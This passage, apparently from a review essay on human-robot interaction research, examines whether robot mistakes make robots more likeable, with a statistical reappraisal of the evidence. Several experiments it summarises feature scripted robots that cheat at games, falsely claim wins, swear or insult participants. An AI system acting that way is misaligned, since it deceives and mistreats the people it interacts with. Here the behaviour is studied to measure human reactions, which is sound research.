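| Strict, correct | 3.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Polite, erring | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Strict, erring | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.00 |

The arm's results strongly support the case against mistakes. Participants rated the strict arm that worked well above the polite arm that erred on all three measures (p < 0.0001 for each). The gap was widest for trust, where the median fell from the top of the scale almost to the bottom. Politeness made no significant difference to the arm's ratings, whether or not it made mistakes.

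Kumar and colleagues found that the correct but strict robot arm did better than the polite but erring one. They report the same result for the maze robot in their abstract, but their tests do not show it. Those two versions of the maze robot did not differ significantly in enjoyment or satisfaction (p = 1.00 for both) or in trust (p = 0.92), and median enjoyment was half a point higher for the polite one that erred. Errors made no detectable difference to ratings of the strict maze robot but significantly lowered all three ratings of the polite one. Participants therefore rated the polite, correct version highest and the other three much alike.

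When the researchers asked which version was best for the task, 60 per cent of the arm group and 62 per cent of the maze group chose the polite version that made no mistakes. In the arm group, 57 per cent named the polite version that made mistakes as the worst. In the maze group, the most common choice for worst was the strict version that made mistakes, at 41 per cent. In the arm group, 43 per cent also named the polite version that made mistakes as the least polite of the four, even though it had greeted and thanked them.

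The reason may be that the two versions made different mistakes. The strict arm brought the cubes in an order that didn't suit the stack. The polite arm asked which colour the participant wanted, then brought a different one. Asking people what they want and then ignoring their answer could easily seem ruder than not asking. It is also arguably a worse error, so the experiment can't show whether courtesy itself made a mistake harder to forgive.

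Participants' written comments were mostly about control. One recalled pressing red and seeing the maze robot go to green. Another called the polite version that made errors the worst "because in this scenario, you lose trust in the robot." A participant in the arm group reported not feeling confident when the robot's actions were unpredictable. Kumar and colleagues suggested that politeness might have raised expectations that the robots then failed to meet, but they did not measure expectations. The polite arm scored lower than the strict arm when both made errors, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.52 for trust).

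Several things could explain why people judged the arm more harshly. It worked in front of them, whereas they saw the maze only through a camera while working on a word puzzle. As engineering students, they may also have known that navigation is difficult. Kumar and colleagues also proposed that people are more forgiving of mistakes they can easily fix. Their results don't fit this well, since misplaced cubes were easy to fix and yet the arm's errors did the most damage. The maze robot's errors may have mattered less because it still visited all three rooms and participants still saw every letter.

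The design also made errors conspicuous, because participants saw the same robot succeed and fail within one session, whereas participants in the experiment by Mirnig and colleagues met either a faulty robot or a flawless one. Seeing both may make people harsher, but it also resembles owning a robot, since an owner knows what it is like when it works. Engineers may care more about performance than most people do, but Kumar and colleagues cite a pilot study by Giorgi and colleagues that found a similar result among older adults, who preferred a friendly robot but did not excuse its errors.

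### Errors in conversation

A greeting on a screen conveys little warmth, so a more expressive robot might have fared better. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory for the scripted Wizard of Oz study. Half met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met a Pepper that used the same script but kept still.

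Each man went through three rounds with the robot Pepper. Each round began with four minutes of small talk about a subject such as travel or music. The man then imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one he had not picked. Finally, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's criticism and could change the order. Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two rounds. In the third it violated social norms but had no technical failures. It interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and defended its choices with illogical arguments.

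The researchers took four kinds of measurement:

- Questionnaires after each round asked about trust and rapport, the sense of getting on well with someone.
- Video recordings showed how often a man changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion, which the researchers used as a measure of its influence.
- A sensor on the forehead tracked oxygen levels in two regions at the front of the brain. One helps people notice uncertainty and broken expectations, and the other helps them work out what someone else intends.
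- Saliva samples, taken at three points, showed the level of oxytocin, a hormone that scientists associate with bonding.

Errors lowered trust in both versions of Pepper. They also reduced its influence score from 0.25 to 0.10, according to Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. The loss of influence is harder to interpret than the loss of trust, because Pepper's arguments were worse in the third round. People may have ignored its arguments about the desert island because they were bad, regardless of how they felt about the robot.

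Topoglu and colleagues also concluded that expressive design can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust. They argue that nods and eye contact lead people to treat a robot as a social partner, so an interruption seems like bad behaviour, whereas the same interruption from a motionless robot seems like a glitch. The brain measurements fit this account, since activity in both regions rose and became more closely coordinated during the expressive robot's errors, a pattern that did not appear with the motionless robot.

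Oxytocin also rose when Pepper made errors, which surprised the researchers because they associated the hormone with affection. In men who met the expressive robot, more closely coordinated brain activity predicted higher oxytocin, higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, and lower trust predicted less willingness to take the robot's advice. The researchers suggest that oxytocin made the men more alert to a partner who was breaking the rules. However, these are exploratory analyses of correlations in about 25 men, so they suggest a possible mechanism but don't establish it.

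Published accounts differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in it fell faster and further. But Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), four of the researchers, wrote in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. They explained that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. Drexel University also describes a sharp fall in trust for both robots, but adds that the fall affected what the men did only with the expressive one. This difference in what the men did is better supported than a difference in how much trust was lost, and it doesn't require the expressive robot to have lost more trust overall.

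The errors came at the end of a long session, when the men may have been tired of Pepper anyway. Topoglu and colleagues checked this with further analyses in which the order varied, and found small effects in the same direction. The participants were all young men, and the researchers want to repeat the work with women, other cultures and other robots. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives some reason for caution about how much a robot's manner matters. Participants thought one of its two robots looked much more human than the other, but the wrong drink lowered opinions of both equally. A human-like body in a video is a weaker social signal than a robot that nods at the person talking to it, so both results can be right.

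### Whether liking fell too

Topoglu and colleagues do not list likeability among the measures in their abstract. The closest measure in their questionnaires is rapport, but neither the abstract nor the universities' accounts report how it changed. The experiment is therefore evidence about trust rather than liking. People may like a robot they don't trust, just as they can like a colleague whose advice they have learned to ignore.

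In Topoglu's (2026) dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, people who worked with a robot on mental tasks reported more trust and rapport, and performed better, when it made no errors. In another experiment, people worked with a robot on four consecutive days, and those who began with a faulty robot reported higher rapport when they switched to one that worked. This suggests that errors can somewhat reduce people's rapport with a robot as well as their trust in it, at least when they are working with it towards a goal.

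Kumar and colleagues asked whether participants enjoyed sharing a conversation with the robot, which is not quite the same as liking it. Lee and colleagues asked directly how much people liked the robot, and their results give little support to the claim that mistakes make robots less liked. Average liking was 3.34 when the robot brought the right drink and 3.41 when it brought the wrong one. Given the standard errors, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about a third of a point to a gain of about half a point. Trust fell by almost a full point in the same comparison. Participants also felt a little less close to the robot after the wrong drink (2.80 compared with 3.17), but the difference was not statistically significant.

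An apology raised liking to 3.72, higher than the score for the robot that made no mistake. Lee and colleagues did not test this difference, and a rough calculation from their standard errors puts it just short of statistical significance. The robot that brought the right drink also had no reason to say anything considerate.

### Robots with a job to do

People who believe that mistakes can make a robot more likeable can reply to most of this evidence that the robots had a job and their errors damaged it. Chris got the wrong drink, the students got the wrong cubes, and Pepper gave bad advice. By contrast, the robot used by Mirnig and colleagues stuttered and fell silent, which delayed participants only a little. Kumar and colleagues note this difference when they describe the earlier result. Their own results with a maze robot give the reply some support, since the robot's errors did little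 to stop people finishing the word, and people hardly held the errors against the strict version.

Supporters can also point to an assistant that did have a job. *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones*, a 2016 Robohub article about a master's project at University College London with the humanoid robot BERT2, concludes that an expressive, communicative robot is likely to be more satisfying to work with and to earn more trust, even if it makes mistakes. This is the opposite of the warning from the Pepper experiment, but it is mainly an argument for expressiveness, since people may have liked the robot's manner enough to put up with its errors. The article also reports that users may lie to a robot to avoid hurting its feelings, so their ratings might be generous too.

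The reply doesn't account for everything. Pepper interrupted people, but so did the NAO that participants liked more for its faults. Pepper's interruptions came with illogical advice, so nobody can tell how much each reduced trust. The Honda robot that pointed to the wrong places interfered with people's work, but they still gave it the best ratings. Lower trust also doesn't always change behaviour. Salem and colleagues reported in 2015 that people thought a faulty robot was less reliable but still did what it asked.

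If mistakes make a robot more liked only when nothing depends on it, the benefit is limited to toys, companions and short demonstrations. Hospitals and warehouses buy robots to do work, and their staff may stop using a faulty robot even if they like it.

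## How well the finding has been replicated

The evidence that mistakes make robots more likeable depends heavily on one experiment with 45 people, by Mirnig and colleagues. Even if their measurements are accurate, the faulty robot's higher score may have been luck. It may also have depended on the novelty of meeting a robot, in which case the effect would fade as people got used to having one around. The published averages give some idea of how plausible luck is, and later experiments with other robots provide a further check.

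### How large the 2017 difference was

The faulty NAO scored 0.37 points higher for likeability than the flawless one. To judge the size of a gap like this, researchers usually divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary from person to person. The standard deviation was 0.49 in the faulty group and 0.70 in the other, or about 0.61 for the two combined, so the standardised difference is 0.37 / 0.61, or about 0.6. By convention, psychologists call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen participant who met the faulty robot would give a higher rating than one who met the flawless robot about two times in three, counting ties as half.

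This estimate is imprecise because the groups had only 21 and 24 people. The standard error of the standardised difference is about √(1/21 + 1/24 + 0.6²/(2 × 45)), or 0.31, so the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from roughly 0.01 to 1.2. The eight mistakes may have increased how much people liked the NAO by anywhere from almost nothing to three-quarters of a point on the five-point scale.

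An experiment's statistical power is its chance of producing a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. To reach the usual target of 80 per cent, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people, where d is the true standardised difference, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power target. That simplifies to 15.7 / d², so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

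| True standardised difference | Power with 45 people | People needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74% | about 25 |
| 0.6 | 50% | about 45 |
| 0.3 | 17% | about 175 |
| 0.2 | 10% | about 395 |

If the 2017 estimate is right, repeating the experiment with another 45 people would have only about a 50% chance of finding a significant difference, so a failure to find one would prove little. But the estimate is probably too high. In an experiment of this size, an observed difference must be about 0.6 or more to count as significant. If the true difference were 0.3, every significant result would overstate it at least twofold. The published figure is almost exactly at that threshold, as it would be if chance had inflated a smaller effect.

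Likeability was also only one of three ratings that Mirnig and colleagues compared. Even if mistakes affected none of them, three independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 14 per cent of the time. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.017. The likeability result (p = 0.044) does not meet that threshold.

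One fair objection to that correction is that the researchers had predicted higher likeability, so they were not claiming success for whichever rating changed. But testing only in the predicted direction would halve the p-value to about 0.022, which is still above the corrected threshold. The study also wasn't preregistered, so readers have to trust that the prediction came before the analysis.

Even without correction, p = 0.044 is modest evidence. A widely used formula, 1 / (−e × p × ln p), gives an upper limit on how strongly a p-value can favour a real difference over none, which here is about 2.7 to 1. Someone who gave the effect a 50 per cent chance before reading the paper should give it at most about 73 per cent afterwards.

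### What a null result can show

The same arithmetic applies to experiments that found no difference. In the 2017 intelligence ratings, the faulty robot scored 0.1 points higher, a standardised difference of about 0.14 with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. The difference was not significant, but the interval is so wide that people may have thought the faulty robot somewhat less intelligent or considerably more so.

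An experiment that finds no significant drop in likeability doesn't show that people like a faulty robot at least as much as a faultless one. With 20 people in each group, a drop has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations in the sample to be significant, and many designers would care about a smaller drop.

To show that two robots are about equally likeable, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, say half a standard deviation in either direction. They then run one test of whether the true difference is above −0.5 and another of whether it is below 0.5. If both tests are significant, they can call the robots equivalent for practical purposes. Both are significant at the 5 per cent level if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies wholly between −0.5 and 0.5 standard deviations.

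For the intelligence ratings, that interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.65. It extends past the upper limit of 0.5, so the two robots cannot be considered equivalent on this measure. It stays above the lower limit of −0.5, which gives some support to the claim that the mistakes did not make the NAO look much less intelligent, but a stricter limit of −0.3 would remove that support. These limits are only illustrations, since Mirnig and colleagues did not set any in advance. If the true difference were zero, an equivalence test with 80 per cent power would need about 70 people per group for limits of ±0.5 and about 190 for limits of ±0.3.

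### Whether novelty could explain it

Novelty alone cannot explain the difference in likeability, because the people who met the flawless NAO were also new to robots. It might explain why both groups gave high ratings. It could explain the gap between them only if it made mistakes in particular more appealing, for example because a stutter is funny at first but becomes tiresome with repetition.

That is quite plausible, and the 2017 experiment could not rule it out. Mirnig and colleagues found that previous experience of robots had no significant influence on the ratings, but they had few experienced participants to compare. The average experience was 1.96 on a scale from 1 (had never seen a robot) to 5 (used one frequently).

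Longer studies are a better test of whether the effect lasts. Biswas and Murray had people meet a robot repeatedly, and Topoglu ran a four-day experiment, but neither study answers the question because neither repeated harmless slips like the NAO robot's until people got used to them.

### Other tests of likeability

A direct replication would use the same robot, script and questionnaire with new people. No preregistered direct replication of the 2017 experiment appears to exist. Researchers have published conceptual replications, which test a similar idea with different robots and errors, often as part of a study about something else.

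*On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, by Flook, Shrinah and colleagues in Bristol, describes two of the most useful experiments, with 160 people in total. They focused on trust, but also used the Godspeed scales and included robots that made no mistakes. The table shows their results beside those of the earlier studies that compared a faulty robot with a faultless one and measured liking for the robot itself.

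| Study | Robot | Participants | Robot error | Liking for the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Two service robots, on video | 317 | Brought the wrong drink | Almost unchanged |
| Salem and colleagues | Honda humanoid | 62 | Gestures that contradicted speech | Higher, but not significantly so compared with matching gestures |
| Mirnig and colleagues | NAO | 45 | Silences, interruptions, speech loops and other slips | Higher (p = 0.044) |
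| Flook and colleagues, first experiment | TIAGo | 100 | Knocked parts off the table | Higher (p = 0.046) |
| Flook and colleagues, first experiment | TIAGo | 100 | Gave a wrong instruction | No significant difference |
| Flook and colleagues, second experiment | Pepper | 60 | Knocked over a pile of objects | No significant difference |
| Flook and colleagues, second experiment | Pepper | 60 | Mistook the experimenter's gender | No significant difference |

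In the first Bristol experiment, TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, told people how to build a toy car from large plastic parts. It pointed at the parts they needed, and a hidden operator advanced it to each new step. For a third of the participants, the robot made no mistakes. For another third, it swept some parts off the table near the start. For the rest, its first instruction was wrong, which made the final step impossible without help.

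The people whose robot knocked parts off the table found it more likeable than people whose robot made no mistakes found theirs. This is the closest result to a successful replication of the 2017 finding, and it came from a different laboratory, using a different robot and a more varied group of participants, with an average age of about 36. But it was the only significant link the researchers found between errors and the Godspeed ratings. Comparing each of the two kinds of error with no error on the questionnaire's five scales gives ten tests, and ten independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 40 per cent of the time.

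A reader interested only in likeability could reasonably correct for just two tests, one for each kind of error, but p = 0.046 would still be above the corrected threshold of 0.025. The result offers some support for the idea that mistakes make robots more likeable, but not enough to settle the question.

In the second experiment, 60 people, nearly all of them Dutch, watched Pepper make one mistake or none and then walked towards it or let it approach. Likeability ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, but only 20 people saw each one, so the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.6. People rated Pepper as less human-like after either mistake (p = 0.025 for the collision and 0.015 for the wrong gender). Human-likeness ratings in 2017 also tended to be lower for the faulty robot, so this unexpected result has a better replication record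 than many of the expected ones.

### Trust in the Bristol experiments

Flook and colleagues expected people to trust a faulty robot less, but found only weak evidence of this. In the toy-car experiment, participants rated their trust in TIAGo from 0 to 10. A randomly chosen participant who met the error-free robot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen one of the other participants about 63 per cent of the time, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation (p = 0.03). The researchers also asked whether people would want the robot in a factory, in an office, in their home or as a carer for a relative. Those answers did not differ significantly between the groups, and correcting for all five questions would raise the p-value for trust to 0.15.

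The kind of error made no detectable difference to trust in either experiment. Whether TIAGo acknowledged its mistake or left the experimenter to deal with it also made no detectable difference.

The Pepper experiment used distance to measure trust and got conflicting results. People walked closer to a Pepper that had knocked things over than to one that had not (p = 0.015), which researchers would normally take as a sign of comfort. But when the clumsy Pepper approached them, they told it to stop sooner. Perhaps people who have seen a robot knock something over are happy to walk up to it but don't want it coming towards them.

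Flook and colleagues attributed some of this to the laboratory setting. Nobody came to harm if the toy car was wrong, most people enjoyed the novelty, and some may have been rating their trust in the researchers. Their null results may therefore reflect the low-stakes setting more than indifference to error, which limits what anyone can infer from them. They called for more replications, preregistered studies and the publication of negative results, and this advice also applies to research on likeability.

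### Recent work on other questions

Many other studies of faulty robots cannot show whether mistakes raise liking, because every robot in them fails or because they do not measure how much people like the robot. *Embodiment Effects in Interactions with Failing Robots* (Kontogiorgos, van Waveren and colleagues, 2020) compared a human-like robot with a smart speaker in several situations where they failed. According to a summary by the blogger mazuha-chi (2020), people preferred the human-like robot overall, but it was harder to understand in difficult situations. The comparison does not show whether people would have liked either machine more or less if it had worked.

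*Take One For the Team* (van Waveren, Carter and Leite, 2019) comes closer to measuring likeability. The researchers varied whether a robot's failure made players lose an escape-room game, and found no difference in how warm, competent or discomforting people thought the robot was. They compared a more severe failure with a less severe one, so the result concerns severity. It can't show that severity has no effect on warmth, since that would take an equivalence test.

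Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved on to how a robot should behave after a mistake. *How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) used the Godspeed likeability scale with videos of a household robot failing at three tasks, but varied what the robot exclaimed afterwards. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026), Kim, Cha and Jo plan an online experiment comparing funny and ordinary apologies from a warehouse robot. Every participant will see an error, and the main outcome is trust.

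Researchers have begun to use preregistration and larger samples to study robot errors, but not to test whether errors make robots more likable. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), a preregistered study, measured how reliable a robot arm seemed to 326 people who watched it try to put a bottle in a bin. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again*, had 54 people work with a robot that failed repeatedly, and found that both earlier failures and the latest one affected trust and perceived intelligence. In *Is it personal*, 132 people sorted laundry with a robot, and failures that affected them personally lowered trust in two of three experiments. Together with the studies by Kumar and colleagues and by Topoglu and colleagues, these make the loss of trust after errors much better tested than any gain in liking.

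Experiments with children also tend to have small samples. A meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 20 studies of children's trust in social robots. It separated trust in a robot's competence from social trust, the belief that the robot will keep a secret or a promise. The researchers estimated that a typical study had only about an 11 per cent chance of detecting the average effect on either kind of trust. A study that compared separate groups would have needed about 500 children in each to raise that chance to 80 per cent.

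Surprisingly, the children trusted a robot's competence more when it made errors. This resembles a pratfall effect for trust, but the result rested on only three effect sizes, and the researchers noted the small samples and large differences between studies. All the included studies of error concerned how reliably the robot did a task, so they did not test harmless social slips. The meta-analysis also leaves open whether errors make children like a robot more, because the researchers included some measures of liking and friendship but had not searched for them systematically.

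### How one result became established

Later accounts have often made the 2017 finding sound firmer than it is. Mirnig and colleagues did so first, writing that their result "confirms the Pratfall Effect", although they had no mediocre robot to test it with. Within months, a headline on the World Economic Forum's website, *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017), presented the result of one experiment as a fact about people in general.

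Scholarly reviews were more careful in tone but left out much the same information. Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues (2021) surveyed nearly 300 works in *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research*. They explained the pratfall effect and cited the 2017 experiment as evidence that it can apply to social robots, but did not give the number of participants or the p-value. They added that researchers have generally studied faulty robots too little.

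*Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* (Förster, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) includes a summary of a talk by Manuel Giuliani, one of the researchers behind the 2017 experiment. The summary gives the size of two video collections, which together show more than 1,100 situations in which a robot erred. It then reports that people liked the faulty robot significantly better, but doesn't give that experiment's sample size. A reader could easily assume that the likeability result was based on as much data as the video collections contain.

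Sceptics make mistakes of this kind too. Flook and colleagues wrote that the 2017 experiment had found no significant effect of errors on trust, but that experiment did not measure trust. In the meta-analysis on children, the researchers grouped faulty robots with more human-like ones because earlier work had found that errors make robots seem more human. Two experiments in the table suggest the opposite. When researchers sort their data using an interpretation like that, later results can seem to support it even if those studies did not test it.

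*Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction* (Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues, 2018) suggests why robot researchers may accept such claims too readily. Most of them trained as engineers, and they tend to question findings from psychology less than findings from their own field. Irfan and colleagues planned to use robots as observers in a study of social facilitation, a textbook effect in which an observer's presence changes how well people perform. They first tried to reproduce the effect with a human observer, but found no difference in performance on any of three tasks and did not go on to test robots.

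Their first attempt had 45 participants, the same number as the likeability experiment, so it too could easily have missed a real effect. It is still sensible to check that an effect occurs with people before looking for it with machines. This would have been especially useful for the pratfall effect, because the able candidate's gain in 1966 was not statistically significant either.

### The defenders' reply

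Mirnig and colleagues cited "repeated evidence" from experiments by Salem and by Ragni and their colleagues, in addition to their own experiment. The later Bristol result with TIAGo is consistent with these findings. A chance result in one laboratory should not keep recurring in others with different robots, errors and participants.

The defenders' argument has some merit. The result with p = 0.044 could favour a real effect by at most about 2.7 to 1, and the TIAGo result by at most about 2.6 to 1. If each team had tested only likeability after a technical failure, the two results together could favour a real effect by up to about 7 to 1. None of the comparisons in the table shows a significant fall in likeability, which also supports the defenders. Several of those experiments were small, but if ordinary mistakes made people strongly dislike robots, at least one experiment would probably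 have detected it.

The agreement is less impressive because the teams did not all measure the same thing. Ragni and colleagues asked about enjoyment, and Salem and colleagues used a likeability score of their own. Selective reporting is also a problem, since neither Salem and colleagues nor the Bristol team set out to test whether mistakes raise liking. Surprising benefits get reported and cited, but a paper may barely mention unchanged likeability or leave it out, so nobody knows how many similar experiments found no effect on liking.

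The defenders' list also leaves out some unfavorable results. Lee and colleagues had by far the largest sample in the table and found almost no change in liking. Mirnig and colleagues themselves report that in the survey by Brooks, Begum and Yanco, people who saw a robot fail rated it rather negatively on a set of questions that included how pleasing it was. Those failures affected a person who needed the robot, so the ratings are compatible with a benefit from harmless slips, but they count against the broader claim that mistakes make any social actor more likeable.

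Nearly all of these results are consistent with a small benefit from harmless mistakes, perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations, but also with no benefit. To distinguish these possibilities, a team could repeat the 2017 script with about 175 people per group, after preregistering equivalence limits and likeability as the one main outcome. This sample would give good power to detect an effect of 0.3, but an effect of 0.2 would require more than twice as many people. At 12 minutes each, 350 participants would take 70 hours of conversation with a NAO.

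## Why a mistake might raise liking

If harmless mistakes do make robots slightly more likeable, there are at least five possible explanations, and each predicts something besides a higher likeability score.

| Account | Why a mistake would raise liking | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Humanising | It brings a superior robot closer to us | The robot seems more human, and only very able robots gain |
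| Amusement | It is funny | People laugh more and enjoy themselves more, but don't respect the robot more |
| Reassurance | It makes the robot less threatening | People feel less uneasy, and wary people gain most |
| Expectation | It corrects an image of perfection from films | People who expected a flawless robot gain most |
| Activity | It gives the robot something new to do | A harmless surprise works as well as a mistake |

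More than one of these explanations could be true, since people may laugh at a stutter partly because they expected perfection. But they have different implications for design. If people like a faulty robot because it amuses them, a designer could give it jokes instead of faults. Amusement fits the existing evidence best, while the humanising explanation, which Aronson and colleagues proposed for people, fits it poorly. Reassurance and expectation have hardly been tested.

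### Seeming more human

The humanising account requires a mistake to make a robot seem more human, and the evidence on this is mixed. Salem and colleagues found that human-likeness ratings rose for their Honda robot. Ratings tended to be lower for the faulty NAO tested by Mirnig and colleagues, and Flook and colleagues found that they fell significantly for Pepper. Mirnig and colleagues pointed out that their NAO made mostly random gestures, whereas the Honda robot's gestures accompanied its speech. That might explain why people found neither version of the NAO very human, but not why the faulty one scored lower.

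The type of mistake may matter more. In *Effects of erring behavior in a human-robot joint musical task*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2021) had people play a melody together with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot that made an error in 60 per cent of the repetitions. For half the participants, iCub pressed one wrong key, as a human player might, and for the other half it moved back and forth between two keys as if stuck in a loop. Before and after playing, participants took the InStance Test, which measures how readily people treat a robot as having intentions. The mechanical loop made participants less inclined to treat iCub that way.

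This could help explain the conflicting human-likeness ratings. The NAO got stuck in speech loops, whereas the Honda robot pointed the wrong way, which people also do. But one of the Pepper robots made another human error, mistaking the experimenter's gender, and people rated it less human-like. Also, Ciardo and colleagues were studying intentions, and a robot can seem to have intentions without seeming human in other ways.

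A similar contrast appeared in a 2010 experiment that Hart ran at Yale with Short and colleagues, which he describes in the university lecture *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. Participants played 20 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot. One version of the robot played fairly. Another announced three times that it had won when it had lost or tied. A third did the same but also changed its hand to the winning gesture. People took the false announcement for a malfunction and the changed hand for cheating. The changed hand also made them more engaged, and they credited the robot with more agency, the capacity to act on its own intentions.

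People did not think better of the robot when they saw more agency in it. *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) reports that participants in the Yale experiment thought the interaction less fair and honest when the robot cheated in either way. Ullman and colleagues then showed 179 people videos of a game of Battleship in which a man or a NAO robot either played honestly or cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. Cheating lowered ratings of the robot's trustworthiness from 5.63 to 2.36 out of 7, and the man's ratings fell by a similar amount.

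People rated the cheating man as slightly less intelligent than the honest one (4.48 compared with 4.68), but the cheating robot as slightly more intelligent than the honest one (5.22 compared with 4.95). Ullman and colleagues suggested that people saw cheating as a sign of intelligence in a robot because it was novel and surprising. Cheating is deliberate, unlike a clumsy blunder, and the researchers did not measure liking. Still, the result shows that we can't assume people judge a robot's misbehaviour as they would a person's, and that a robot can break the rules without seeming any less superior.

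### Errors at a human rate

The humanising account also requires people to like a robot more because it seems human. The most direct test is *Task-related errors as a catalyst for empathy towards embodied pedagogical agents* (2025), in which researchers at Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany had 39 people take a general-knowledge quiz with help from a NAO robot. Participants answered each question, heard the robot's suggestion and could then change their answer.

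The researchers first gave the questions to 43 other people, who got 43 per cent wrong on average. They then programmed three versions of the robot, which got 4, 7 and 10 of the 15 questions wrong. Seven mistakes was close to the human average. When the robot made a mistake, it gave the wrong answer that people had chosen most often. Each participant took two quizzes, one with a humble robot and one with a domineering robot that had the same error rate.

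The robot with the human-like error rate seemed more human than the one that made the fewest errors. This supports the idea that the right number of mistakes can humanise a robot, at least when people make the same kinds of mistakes. The difference in likeability was not statistically significant, but the paper is inconsistent about it. The results section treats the prediction about liking as confirmed, while the discussion reports partial support and later says that errors lowered likeability.

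The confusion seems to come from the statistical model, which tested how closely human-likeness and liking were related within each group. The relationship was strongest among people whose robot made errors at the human rate (a standardised coefficient of 0.59, p = 0.002) and was not significant in the other groups. People in that group who found the robot more human also tended to like it more, but that does not mean the group as a whole liked its robot more than the others liked theirs. Liking the robot could also have led people to rate it higher on everything, including how human it seemed.

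The experiment had 13 people per group, so it could reliably detect only large differences in likeability, of roughly one standard deviation. It also had no robot that answered everything correctly, so it could not show whether a few mistakes are better than none. The researchers suggested that people may judge a tutor mainly by whether it helps them learn, and so might find an error-prone tutor more human without liking it more.

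### Ability and blunders together

On the humanising account, a blunder should raise liking only for robots that people see as highly able, because a mediocre robot has no superiority for the blunder to reduce. The other four accounts do not make this prediction. Testing it requires the four groups of the 1966 experiment, and no published robot study appears to have used that design.

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) comes closest to testing how people react when a competent robot makes a mistake. It varied the robot's competence and attentiveness separately. The robot either found cubes or failed to, and either followed the participant or waited in place. But failing to find the cubes was both the robot's incompetence and its mistake, so the experiment can't show how people react to a mistake by a competent robot. The paper cites an earlier finding that a robot's competence raised cognitive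 trust, which concerns its abilities, but did not change affective trust, which is based on emotion. If competence has little influence on how people feel about a robot, it may also have little influence on whether a mistake makes them like it more.

The Chemnitz quiz could easily be adapted into the missing experiment. Its best robot answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly and its worst 33 per cent, not far from the 92 and 30 per cent of the two College Bowl candidates. Researchers would only need to show half of each group the robot dropping something or stuttering between questions. These would be peripheral blunders in Jones's sense, because they have nothing to do with knowing the answers.

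Such an experiment would have to be large. To detect an interaction with 80 per cent power, each of the four groups needs about 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 31.4 / d² people, where d is the difference between the blunder's effect on liking for the able robot and its effect on liking for the mediocre one, in standard deviations. This is twice the number per group needed to compare two robots, because the calculation uses four uncertain averages instead of two. If a blunder raised liking for the able robot by 0.3 standard deviations and didn't affect liking for the mediocre one, the experiment would need about 350 people per group, or 1,400 in total. If it also lowered liking for the mediocre robot by 0.3, about 90 per group would be enough.

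### Amusement or novelty

The amusement account fits the data more easily because it does not require the robot to seem human or superior. It predicts that people will enjoy a faulty robot more without respecting it more. Participants in the 2017 experiment often smiled and laughed at the NAO's mistakes, and some called them funny, but they did not rate the faulty robot as significantly more intelligent. Ragni and colleagues found that people enjoyed a game more against an erring robot, even though they thought it less competent.

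There is less evidence that the laughter raised liking. Mirnig and colleagues had both video and likeability ratings for 19 people who met the faulty robot, but did not report whether those who laughed more also liked the robot more. That analysis would have given only a rough answer, because with 19 people a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant.

Laughter may also have been a response to novelty, since a stuttering robot does something that a faultless one never does. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) included a control that helps to isolate the effect of novelty. Eighty people each played 30 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against a NAO. The first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20, the robot did something unusual. Depending on the group, it changed its hand to win, swore, told the participant that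 they still "suck at this game", or announced that it needed to stretch its hand and then stretched it. The stretch served as the control because it was new but harmless and broke no social norm.

Participants showed much less emotion when the robot stretched than when it cheated, swore or insulted them. The two rounds with the stretch, out of 30, accounted for 6.5 per cent of the words that participants spoke to the robot, almost exactly the share expected from two ordinary rounds. The figure was 10 per cent for swearing, 15 per cent for insults and 35 per cent for cheating. Novelty alone therefore doesn't seem to produce a strong reaction, although stretching a hand is not a very interesting novelty.

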